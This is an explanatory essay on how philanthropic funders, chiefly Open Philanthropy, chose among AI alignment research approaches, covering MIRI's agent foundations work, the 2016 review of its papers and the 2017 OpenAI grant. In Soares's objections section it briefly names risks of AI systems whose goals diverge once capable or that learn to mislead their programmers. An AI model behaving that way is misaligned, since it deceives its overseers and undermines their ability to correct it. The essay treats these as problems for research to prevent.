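# Alignment funding decisions that were later reassessed

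## Who funded alignment research, and what it means to say a grant was a mistake

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the aims their designers intend. Until about 2015, very few people worked on it full-time. Philanthropic funders then began to support it in earnest, and they had to choose between approaches before anyone could know which would work. People in the field still argue about several of those choices. The best-known disputes concern the doubts of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, about a mathematical research programme called agent foundations; its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017; and later funding for interpretability and evaluations.

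### The problem and four kinds of work on it

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, explained the difficulty at a research event in June 2017 (transcript published by GiveWell, 2017). Many AI systems learn by repeatedly trying something and adjusting to the score they receive from a formula called a reward function. This works well for a goal that is easy to write down, such as maximising the money in a bank account. It works badly for a goal like making the world a nice place, because nobody knows how to write the formula. Karnofsky feared that very capable systems would arrive while people could still give them only goals that were easy to write down. A system can also score well in training and still learn a goal its designers never wanted, which shows only when its circumstances change, but his example leaves this difficulty out.

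Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Its proponents hope to make advanced AI understandable before anyone builds it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, has been the main organization working on it. A typical project asks how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. This problem is called logical uncertainty, and it is part of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, a branch of agent foundations.

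Empirical deep-learning safety work consists of experiments on trained neural networks. Karnofsky's example was a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip, for which there was no ready-made reward function. A person watched pairs of clips and, from each pair, picked the one that looked closer to a backflip, and the system learned from these choices.

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. A researcher might trace how an image classifier combines units that respond to wheels and windows into a unit that responds to cars. Much of this work is experimental too, but it has its own methods and later received its own funding.

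Evaluations are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and people use them to judge its risk. An evaluator might give a model access to a mock company network and record how many machines it breaks into.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy began in 2012 as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, mainly to help Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, give away their fortune. It separated from GiveWell in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff find and recommend grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff, pays for most of them. Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna.

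Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the small grantmaking platform Manifund, puts its 2025 spending on the field at $409 million, against $60 million for the next largest funder. When one funder is that dominant, a line of work it turns down has few other sources of money, and a mistaken refusal is harder for others to correct.

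Three smaller funders also supported alignment research. The Future of Life Institute, a research and outreach organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, ran an early competition for AI safety grants in 2015. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made small, early-stage grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, not much more than OpenAI received in a single grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, started in 2019, mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It has a panel of recommenders read applications and uses a simulation program to help turn their views into grants.

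### How a grant gets made

In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner described how Open Philanthropy made grants in its early years. A grant investigator, usually the programme officer for the field, found a candidate and asked what the money would buy, where else the grantee could get it, what Open Philanthropy would hope for and what could go wrong. If senior staff were interested, the investigator looked into it further and then needed their approval for the grant. In hard cases, the investigator also consulted advisers. For a 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy consulted four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers.

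Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the current version, which has the same basic structure. A typical investigation takes one to three months. Good Ventures or another funding partner then runs its own formal approval, but more than 99.5 per cent of the grants that reach that point are paid, so the decision is effectively made earlier. Afterwards the investigator checks in with most grantees, commonly every six months, and Coefficient does not ask for written reports by default. A renewal involves a new investigation, which looks at progress since the last grant. Renewal is therefore a separate decision, which can be a mistake even if the original grant was not.

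Grant decisions at Open Philanthropy depend heavily on the investigator. Under a rule in force by 2017, senior staff had to be persuaded of the case for at least half of a programme officer's spending. For up to another 40 per cent, they needed only to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last tenth could go to grants that made no sense to them. The reasoning behind an Open Philanthropy grant is therefore often that of two or three people. The same is true of smaller funders. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, an outgoing manager wrote that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and gave this as the main reason for retiring the name instead of handing it to a new team.

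Many of the grants in dispute were for general support, meaning that the recipient could spend the money on anything within its mission. Such a grant is a bet on an organisation, and outsiders read it as one. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any figure for MIRI in 2016 between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and it chose $500,000 as the sum that would "most accurately signal our attitude". Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) says that a larger grant might have signalled a stronger endorsement than Open Philanthropy thought right at the time, particularly since it had made few other grants in the field. MIRI (2016) also used the grant as a signal, presenting it to supporters as "a major announcement" and its largest grant to date, shortly before a fundraiser. So a grant can do good or harm that has little to do with what the money buys, by influencing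 whom other donors and researchers take seriously.

### Three ways for a grant to be wrong

Unlike a company that keeps investing badly, a foundation that keeps making bad grants doesn't run out of money. Coefficient Giving itself lists "poor feedback loops" among philanthropy's failings. Foundations do get criticism, but criticism of a grant can mean quite different things.

Suppose a foundation with $10 million a year for AI safety gives $2 million of it to a university group, which builds a tool for finding the training examples that led a chatbot to a particular answer. Five years later, the grant has three critics. The first says that AI companies used the tool mainly to build stronger models sooner, and that the world would be safer if the group had never received the money. This critic alleges a sign error, meaning that the funder paid for something that did net harm. A funder can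 also make a sign error by refusing to fund useful work that it wrongly believes is harmful. The second critic accepts that the tool did some good, but says that another team that applied that year would have achieved more with the same $2 million by testing whether chatbots deceive their users. That would be a ranking error. The third thinks the tool was the best option available, but complains that the group needed $6 million and had been asking for two years. That would be a size error, which covers giving too much, too little or too late.

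Each charge requires comparing the grant with a different alternative: for a sign error, no grant at all; for a ranking error, the same money spent on other work; and for a size error, the same work funded with a different sum or at an earlier date. Evidence for one charge may therefore not support another. For example, proof that the deception team was excellent wouldn't show that the tool was harmful.

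Ranking and size errors can be hard to tell apart, though, and which one is at issue depends on whether the foundation spent its whole budget. If it spent the full $10 million, every extra dollar for the tool came out of something else, so giving the tool too much meant ranking it too high. But if it ended the year with $4 million unspent, it could have paid for both the tool and the deception team, and the complaint that it picked the wrong one is really a complaint that it spent too little.

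Funders do sometimes admit that they gave too little early on. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she regretted Open Philanthropy's delay in funding work on lead poisoning, though nobody thinks it was the wrong cause. Open Philanthropy identified it as a possible cause in 2019 but then moved slowly, partly because it chose to wait for more data.

### Good bets that lose

A critic also has to say whether they are judging the grant ex ante or ex post. An ex ante judgement uses only what the funder knew at the time of the decision, or could have found out with reasonable effort, while an ex post judgement uses what happened afterwards. The two can give opposite answers when luck affects the outcome.

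Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected number is also 500. If the first grant would prevent only 400 deaths, the second would be the better choice, even though nine times in ten it would save nobody. When it fails, an observer can correctly say that 400 people died who need not have. But concluding from this that the funder chose badly is outcome bias, which means judging the quality of a decision by its result instead of by the information available when someone made it. The same bias makes a reckless grant that happens to succeed look like foresight.

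In a 2016 essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy said it would back work more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough, and predicted that outsiders would often mistake good bets for poor decisions. But this defence covers almost anything, because if a funder expects nine failures in ten, it is hard to say what would count against it.

A failed grant is weaker evidence of poor judgement than one might think. Suppose the funder gave a project a 10 per cent chance of success and a critic gave it 1 per cent. The funder then thought failure 90 per cent likely and the critic thought it 99 per cent likely, so a failure should shift a neutral person's odds towards the critic by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Ten independent failures would shift them by a factor of about 2.6, and a funder whose estimates were perfectly accurate would still see ten failures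 out of ten about 35 per cent of the time. A single success would shift the odds tenfold towards the funder. Counting hits and misses across a few large grants therefore can't settle who judged better. A failure is stronger evidence when it happens in the way an objector predicted, for the reasons the objector gave.

A funder can assess its judgment better over many grants than from a single one. Open Philanthropy asked investigators to include predictions with probabilities in their internal write-ups, and Karnofsky planned to check after a few years whether the things they had called 80 per cent likely had happened 80 per cent of the time. This would test whether the investigators' confidence matched their accuracy, but not whether they had picked the best projects.

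### What a fair verdict needs

A grant's results can also mislead when the funder did not cause them. The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid a few months later, the first funder made little difference even to a very successful project. Likewise, a funder did not cause a harm that would have happened anyway. Usually nobody can observe the alternative, but the 2015 competition came unusually close. Open Philanthropy waited to see the applications before offering to add money. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that Open Philanthropy's staff first concluded that the institute would have to reject a number of promising proposals with the $6 million available. In a later follow-up, Open Philanthropy estimated that about ten projects would probably have lost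 some value if a member of its staff had not helped with their budgets. It also thought it possible, though unlikely, that an adviser had kept money away from projects that would have harmed the field. Both estimates call for some caution because Open Philanthropy was judging its own usefulness.

A fair reassessment needs the reasons the funder recorded and the objections people made at the time, the outcome, and some estimate of what would have happened without the grant. The objections matter because they show what the funder could have known. If nobody thought of an argument against a 2017 grant until 2023, even a good argument isn't evidence that the funder was careless.

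The recorded reasons are fullest for the early grants. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Its public grant pages are also separate from its working papers. According to *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafts the pages, the investigator approves them, and the grantee sometimes sees them before they appear. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also finished an internal review of its AI grants' impact and the lessons learned, but Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* said only that it might publish a summary. An outsider who judges a grant by what was known when it was made is therefore judging the case the funder chose to publish, which may be weaker or stronger than the one that persuaded it.

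The grants that people argue about are also unrepresentative, because they tend to be large, public and tied to a famous organisation. People rarely write about a modest grant that trained two good researchers. Rejected applicants get even less attention. One funding round on grantmaking.ai in 2026 paid for 33 projects out of 581 applications, and few people will ever ask what became of the other 548. Failed projects can be hard to find too. When someone asked Karnofsky in 2017 whether bold philanthropy had historically succeeded, the successes were easy to name, but it was "too hard to find all the things that didn't work". Disputes about alignment grants probably make funders look worse at choosing projects than they were, and hide most of the good projects they rejected.

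## 2013 to 2017: agent foundations research and the review that doubted it

### Why MIRI turned to mathematics

Before 2013 MIRI did little technical research. Under its old name, the Singularity Institute, it split its effort between research, training in rational thinking and a yearly conference. Early in 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI decided to focus on "Friendly AI" mathematics, which grew into agent foundations. It stopped the training and left most of the conference to another organisation.

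Some of the reasons were practical. MIRI (2013) explained that very few people could do useful research on AI strategy, whereas its own Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory, and that academics would take up mathematics more readily. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, also thought that MIRI had to start making technical progress "since no one else will". MIRI's output changed quickly, and its *2013 in Review* reports roughly as much public research of this kind in that year as in all previous years combined.

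The main reason, though, was an argument that Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, reconstructed in 2017 after many conversations with MIRI's staff. An advanced AI system may become so capable that nobody can correct it. If its designers have no satisfactory theory of how it should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes in building it, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. So they need the theory before they build the system.

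Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser, called this a decent summary but changed the step about minor mistakes. He thought that some early design choices look small but make everything built on them very hard to fix, not that every bug in an advanced system would be dangerous. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. That choice still causes security holes. Soares expected most serious flaws in an advanced AI either to stop it working or to be noticed before anyone used it, so his argument depends on the remaining few that are both hidden and hard to undo.

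This view also determined which problems MIRI worked on. MIRI (2015) chose them by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, if designers with a computer the size of Jupiter still couldn't describe a safe system, they must lack some piece of understanding. In a project summary on the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI compared this work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions in 1903, long before anyone reached space. The comparison is a little generous to MIRI, because Tsiolkovsky already knew what physical principle a rocket would use, whereas nobody in 2015 knew how an advanced AI would work.

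Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divided highly reliable agent design into four topics. One was how a reasoner should model a world that contains the reasoner itself. Another was decision theory, particularly how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice or are running the same program. A third, "Vingean reflection", was how a system could trust a more capable successor whose reasoning it couldn't follow step by step. The remaining topic was logical uncertainty, the subject of most of the work that Open Philanthropy later reviewed.

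### Logical uncertainty in a single digit

Ordinary probability theory rules out a one-in-ten chance that a particular digit of π is a 5, even if the digit is so far along that nobody has time to compute it. Yet most people would give that answer, and it seems right.

Under the axioms of probability theory, if statement A logically implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The definition of π implies either that a given digit of π is a 5 or that it isn't. Anyone who is certain of the definition must therefore give the claim that the digit is a 5 a probability of exactly 1 or exactly 0, but can't find out which without doing the calculation. In effect, the theory describes a reasoner that already knows every consequence of everything it knows, which no real machine does.

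A theory for real reasoners has to relax the rules without making the probabilities meaningless. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, described two properties worth keeping. First, the probabilities should be consistent with logical relations. The digit can't be both a 5 and a 3, so the probabilities of those two claims mustn't add up to more than 1. Second, the probabilities should reflect observed patterns. A reasoner who has seen many digits, none more common than the others, should be as confident in a 5 as in a 3. MIRI had a simple method for each property, in two papers from 2016, but the methods weren't compatible. Its attempts to combine them led to logical induction, a result that MIRI published that September and regarded as much more important than either paper.

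None of this was meant for practical use. When a reviewer complained that one method would take far too long to run, Soares replied that earlier theories of ideal reasoning couldn't be run at all, so a method that finishes eventually was progress. He also didn't expect advanced AI to reason by proving theorems. He used logic because it was the simplest setting in which to study a reasoner that can't work out everything its knowledge implies. Any AI that plans in the real world will have the same limit, and he wanted its designers to understand how it handles that limit.

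### Did funders favour this work?

The accounts only partly support the view that funders in these years backed mathematics and neglected experiments. How far they support it depends on whether one counts money or people.

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $3.28 million that year, so MIRI accounted for half. Its share was slightly higher in 2014, at about $950,000 out of $1.75 million. In 2016 the field's spending doubled to $6.56 million while MIRI's barely grew, so MIRI's share fell to 27 per cent. The totals cover only groups that explicitly worked on the risk from superintelligent machines, and the figures for companies are rough guesses.

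However, little of MIRI's money came from foundations. In 2015, grants made up only $167,000 of its income of about $1.6 million, and individual supporters gave the rest. These donors were the most likely to have favoured agent foundations in those years, and many presumably gave because they already accepted MIRI's view of the problem.

The Future of Life Institute was the first funder to spread money widely. After it held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research, and the institute invited proposals. About 300 applicants together requested $105 million. In July the institute picked 37 projects. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the awards at $7.1 million, although the grants it lists add up to about $6.7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. GiveWell described the competition as the first set of grants that explicitly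 sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

Agent foundations research received only about 4 per cent of the listed total. A MIRI team under Benya Fallenstein received $250,000, and Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to write software for programs that reason about programs like themselves. MIRI received a separate $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project. Stuart Russell at Berkeley received $342,727 for work on value alignment, and a new strategy centre under Nick Bostrom at Oxford received $1.5 million.

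But the institute didn't put much into experiments on neural networks either. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. That project, at Georgia Tech, received $121,642 to work on predicting when such a network will be wrong. GiveWell suspected the terms of the competition were partly responsible. The institute had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, which made applying less worthwhile for leading laboratories, and some strong applicants withdrew. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Over three years, the programme averaged about $2.2 million a year for 37 teams, compared with $1.65 million for MIRI alone.

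MIRI had a larger share of the field's researchers than of its money. At the end of 2016, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, it had seven research fellows, while Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. MIRI therefore had between half and two-thirds of the researchers in these four groups, with about a quarter of the field's money. Counting academics would lower MIRI's share of researchers. The shares differed partly because companies paid much more, so a researcher's move from a non-profit to DeepMind raised the field's recorded spending without adding anyone to the field. MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project in the field, so a newcomer to alignment would probably have encountered the research problems in it early on.

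MIRI's early donors had very little empirical safety work to fund instead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford, appeared in mid-2016. It listed problems that people could study by experiment, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things in its way, but it was a research agenda and reported few results. The experiment in which a simulated robot learned a backflip from human preferences came out in 2017. A donor in 2014 who wanted deep-learning safety experiments would have had to find researchers and persuade them to start. It is therefore hard to accuse the early donors of ranking their options wrongly, and fairer to criticize funders in general for not trying to create the alternative sooner.

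The 2015 competition gives some idea of how that would have gone. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Dewey picked out four of the projects as particularly likely to help the field grow, and the update lists nine more that Open Philanthropy might have funded itself. It also reports a growing worry that some academics were relabeling as safety research work they would have done anyway. So the money brought in new people, but it bought less new safety work than the number of projects suggests.

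### The 2016 review

By the summer of 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI. Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, led the investigation, which was unusually thorough for the sum involved. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and especially how it related to making AI safe.

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional employee would achieve. It also wanted to avoid older papers that one of its advisers, Paul Christiano, might have helped write. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth, by Fallenstein and Kumar, with software that reasons about software like itself.

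Two of the four technical advisers read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI considered the fifth item, logical induction, its best result. It hadn't written the result up and had asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, and the outside reviewers never saw it. Afterwards the staff and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

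The reviewers mostly found MIRI's technical progress nontrivial but unimpressive. One outside reviewer called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area. Another found gaps in a central proof, for which MIRI then published clarifications. The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was the exception, since its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Overall, Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought the same student would do substantially better with one.

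That comparison did MIRI a lot of damage, and it is harsher than the evidence justifies. It was based on five items, chosen partly to show what recent hires could do, rather than on MIRI's whole output. But MIRI chose the items within those limits, and they were meant to be good examples.

The advisers' verdict on relevance mattered more. They generally didn't believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks from AI, though some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. As an example of good research, one adviser cited work on Q-learning, a popular method by which a system learns how valuable each situation is. Q-learning tends to overestimate that value. Researchers had started from this flaw in an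 existing method, found a correction, and used it to improve the performance of modern deep-learning systems.

All four advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They knew the alternatives to MIRI's approach as well as anyone, but they were also judging a competitor to their own agenda. It would be a mistake to dismiss their views for that reason, because there was hardly anyone else to ask and because Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. GiveWell also had ties to MIRI that could have biased it in MIRI's favor. By 2015 Muehlhauser had left MIRI for GiveWell, and Soares shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

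MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year, and it had $2.4 to $2.6 million in reserve. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Because it had doubts about the research, it chose to give $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal. It still made a grant because it wasn't sure that its assessment was right, given how few people were qualified to make one, and because it expected MIRI to attract less money from traditional sources than other safety research would. It also credited MIRI with having written about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and with drawing people into the field. But it believed that MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

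That summer, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to a new centre at Berkeley led by Russell, eleven times as much as MIRI received. Its grant to OpenAI the following March was sixty times as large as MIRI's. The largest institutional funder therefore did not favour agent foundations, whatever private donors did before 2016.

### What MIRI had predicted

Before the papers went out, Beckstead asked MIRI what it expected the reviewers to think. Soares replied with rough probabilities that the outside reviewers would find each paper bad, middling or good.

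| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Mostly unexcited |
| Asymptotic convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Gaps in the proof; little new |
| Optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-producing reflection (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

He was right about the general reception but wrong about the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which he had given only a 10 per cent chance of a good review. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the asymptotic convergence result incorrect, but a reviewer said that the proof, as written, failed to establish the result.

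MIRI also expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Yudkowsky had explained why in an email before the reviews. He thought the ideas that end up making AI safe would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would find them obvious.

If that is right, the outside reviews were weak evidence. If Soares's figures describe how reviewers treat valuable work, a valuable paper like the one on inductive coherence would fail to get a good review 80 per cent of the time. Even if worthless papers always failed, a disappointing review should shift the odds towards "worthless" by a factor of only 1/0.8, or 1.25. But this defence would protect almost any research programme. If experts can't recognise good work, a donor has little to go on except trust in the researchers. That October, one sceptic asked Soares what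 chance MIRI had of convincing the rest of the field if Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before and had given it 100 hours, remained unconvinced.

Soares took some of the blame. Dewey had kept asking which specific disaster each problem would help prevent, and Soares had tried to answer. Soares thought he should have said at once that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. Halfway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood so far, which showed that the two had misunderstood each other on many points. Soares also regretted the selection of papers. He had thought another paper, on a problem in game theory, had a better than 40 per cent chance of impressing outside reviewers, but Open Philanthropy left it out because the paper didn't meet its other criteria.

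Soares agreed that neither of the two 2016 papers on logical uncertainty was compelling by itself. He also agreed that, by default, people would probably build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how those systems reason. He said the disagreement was about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and whether basic research could change what kind of system came first.

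I think the second of these was decisive. The advisers' strongest objection assumed that deep learning would produce transformative AI fairly soon. If theorists can't change that, a theory that doesn't apply to deep learning is of little use. Soares hoped that theory would help move the field towards systems that people could understand, a shift he compared in size to the earlier one from hand-written expert systems to deep learning. Nobody had shown that a group of seven researchers could bring about such a shift. But the reviewers had been asked about the quality and relevance of particular papers, and reading those papers closely couldn't settle whether the group could do it.

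The review may also have reduced donations to MIRI. Its fundraiser that autumn brought in $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of its basic target, whereas two fundraisers in 2015 had raised about $960,000. Soares didn't know whether regular donors gave less because they were persuaded by the criticism or because they assumed Open Philanthropy would now pay. If either explanation is correct, the grant added less than $500,000 to MIRI's income, although donations in November and December made up the shortfall against the target.

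### Dewey's 10 per cent

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its doubts in more detail. Dewey did so in 2017, giving his own views and warning that some of what he said was very likely mistaken. He tried to estimate how likely it was that highly reliable agent design, once mature, would significantly help researchers build aligned systems.

MIRI wanted complete descriptions of good reasoning, derived from axioms. Dewey first asked whether such a theory would apply to advanced AI, and tentatively put the chance at 25 per cent. He couldn't find any case where someone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. The closest existing theory, a mathematical model of an ideal agent called AIXI, had been around for years without being used this way. Even a correct theory might need too much computation, or use concepts that have little to do with how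 neural networks work.

Dewey then considered how few AI researchers supported the work. MIRI's position outside academia and different writing style could have explained this, but most reviewers had described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, which suggests that they understood what they were rejecting. Researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI had proposed, such as how to build a system that doesn't resist correction. As a counterexample to his own argument, Dewey noted that few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance in philosophy. He attributed that to social dynamics and poor communication, but he had independent reasons to think well of the decision theory and none for highly reliable agent design.

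These two considerations left him with an estimate of about 20 per cent for a world in which people did relatively little other alignment research.

Dewey was particularly optimistic about another kind of research, which would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when it was unsure. The system could then reach a catastrophic decision only through a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed. He borrowed an argument from Christiano that the system wouldn't need a perfect grasp of human values. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to see that they don't want to be killed, and a system that starts out roughly right will ask questions and avoid manipulating anyone, so people can correct the rest. Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that work along these lines was more promising than MIRI's. If it succeeded, MIRI's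 theory would have little left to contribute.

That lowered Dewey's estimate to about 10 per cent, which he considered the right number for making decisions. He evidently didn't multiply his estimates, which would have given 5 per cent if MIRI's theory mattered only in the 25 per cent of cases where the other approach was less promising, and if the two questions were independent. A higher figure makes sense if the theory could still be useful alongside the other approach, and Dewey allowed that parts of it, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for reliability.

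There are reasons to fund research that will probably not help. One is hits-based giving, since a 10 per cent chance of helping isn't small when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Another is counterfactual impact. Suppose a rival line of research has a 50 per cent chance of being important, but other funders would pay nine-tenths of the cost anyway. Very roughly, a new funder would be responsible for a tenth of the benefit, so its contribution would be worth the equivalent of a 5 per cent chance. Research that nobody else will support is then the better use of money, even if it has only a 10 per cent chance of being important. Dewey thought that MIRI's work was much more likely than other alignment research to be neglected by both researchers and funders.

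MIRI could also use money immediately, while most other technical safety work needed a good deal of Open Philanthropy's staff time before it could absorb a grant. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million. If staff time limited the other work, the extra $1 million a year wouldn't have come out of the budget for experiments. In that case, anyone who thinks MIRI deserved the larger sum is objecting to the size of the grant, not to how Open Philanthropy ranked MIRI against other work.

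Field-building was the main consideration against MIRI. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants at that time to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks from AI. Few AI researchers found MIRI's research interesting, so it was a poor way to attract them.

He concluded that there should be enough of this work to keep producing evidence about whether it applied to advanced AI, and to let other researchers come across it and perhaps be persuaded. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. So the 10 per cent justified keeping MIRI going in case his own judgement was wrong. He thought it would be incorrect to put the chance that MIRI's researchers were closer to the truth than he was at only 1 per cent, since they had been thinking carefully about these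 risks for longer than almost anyone.

### Soares's objections

Soares replied in the same discussion that he thought Dewey's account overemphasized "unknown unknowns", the idea that theory protects against dangers nobody can name. He argued that MIRI could name many dangers. For example, a system might pursue a goal that matches the intended one while it is weak but diverges from it once it becomes capable, or it might learn to mislead its programmers. These dangers didn't match MIRI's research problems one to one, because a better understanding of how a system reasons should help with many dangers at once.

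This makes the case for the research more sensible but harder to test. A funder can ask whether a theory has prevented a particular fault, but it is much less clear how to check whether it has improved understanding in general. After more than 100 hours, Dewey still found MIRI's more detailed arguments unpersuasive.

Soares also disputed the lesson that Dewey drew from AIXI. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, so people who knew those ideas gained little from the combination. He considered the theories of Turing, Shannon and Bayes better precedents. Engineers don't build a computer by approximating a Turing machine, but they would be much worse at designing and analysing computers without the theory. Bayesian reasoning had been useful to machine learning in the same way, and he expected a good account of logical uncertainty to be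 useful too.

These examples show that basic theory can matter greatly to engineering, and Dewey accepted that basic science had an outstanding record. They help less in deciding whether to fund a particular theory, because they include only theories that succeeded. Dewey was asking how often axiomatic theories of reasoning had helped with actual AI systems, while Soares was citing the greatest contributions of mathematics to computing.

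Soares's remaining argument was that it would be particularly hard to improvise, late in development, a way to make sure a system directs its reasoning at the right problem. Designers who understood only what their experiments had shown them would have to guess at key decisions. Dewey expected earlier, weaker systems to fail in informative ways, so that researchers watching for trouble could notice that they needed more theory and go back for it. He admitted that some failures might not appear until a system was very capable. Their disagreement over money therefore depended largely on whether they expected AI to give enough warning, and in 2017 neither had much evidence about that.

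## March 2017: the $30 million grant to OpenAI

If Dewey was right about early warnings, safety researchers needed to be where people were building the most advanced systems, which was often in private laboratories.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had launched one such laboratory, OpenAI, as a non-profit in December 2015. Its mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely, but in early 2017 most of its work went into making AI more capable. That March, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended a general support grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work.

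He planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for close analysis of future policy problems, and for good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups that worried about AI risk, such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

The grant was much larger than anything Open Philanthropy had previously done in the field. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI risk by October of that year at about $7.5 million, a quarter of the OpenAI grant. The grant made up three-quarters of the roughly $40 million that Karnofsky reported for AI risk in 2017.

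### The published case

The argument began with transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) had defined as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy believed that only a few organisations outside universities and governments were explicitly trying to build it, had top researchers and were advancing the state of the art. It thought these organisations would probably be essential to safety, because they could give researchers a good place to do technical safety work, make the subject respectable, and would help shape policy if transformative AI seemed close.

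Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind fitted this description best, relying largely on its technical advisers. A third company, Vicarious, might also have fitted, but it published too little for Open Philanthropy to be confident. In practice the choice was narrower, because OpenAI was a non-profit and Open Philanthropy could make a grant to it. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017) records Karnofsky's explanation that philanthropists had a playbook for building an academic field, but that he had had no idea how to influence industry, "because we can't make a grant to Google Brain".

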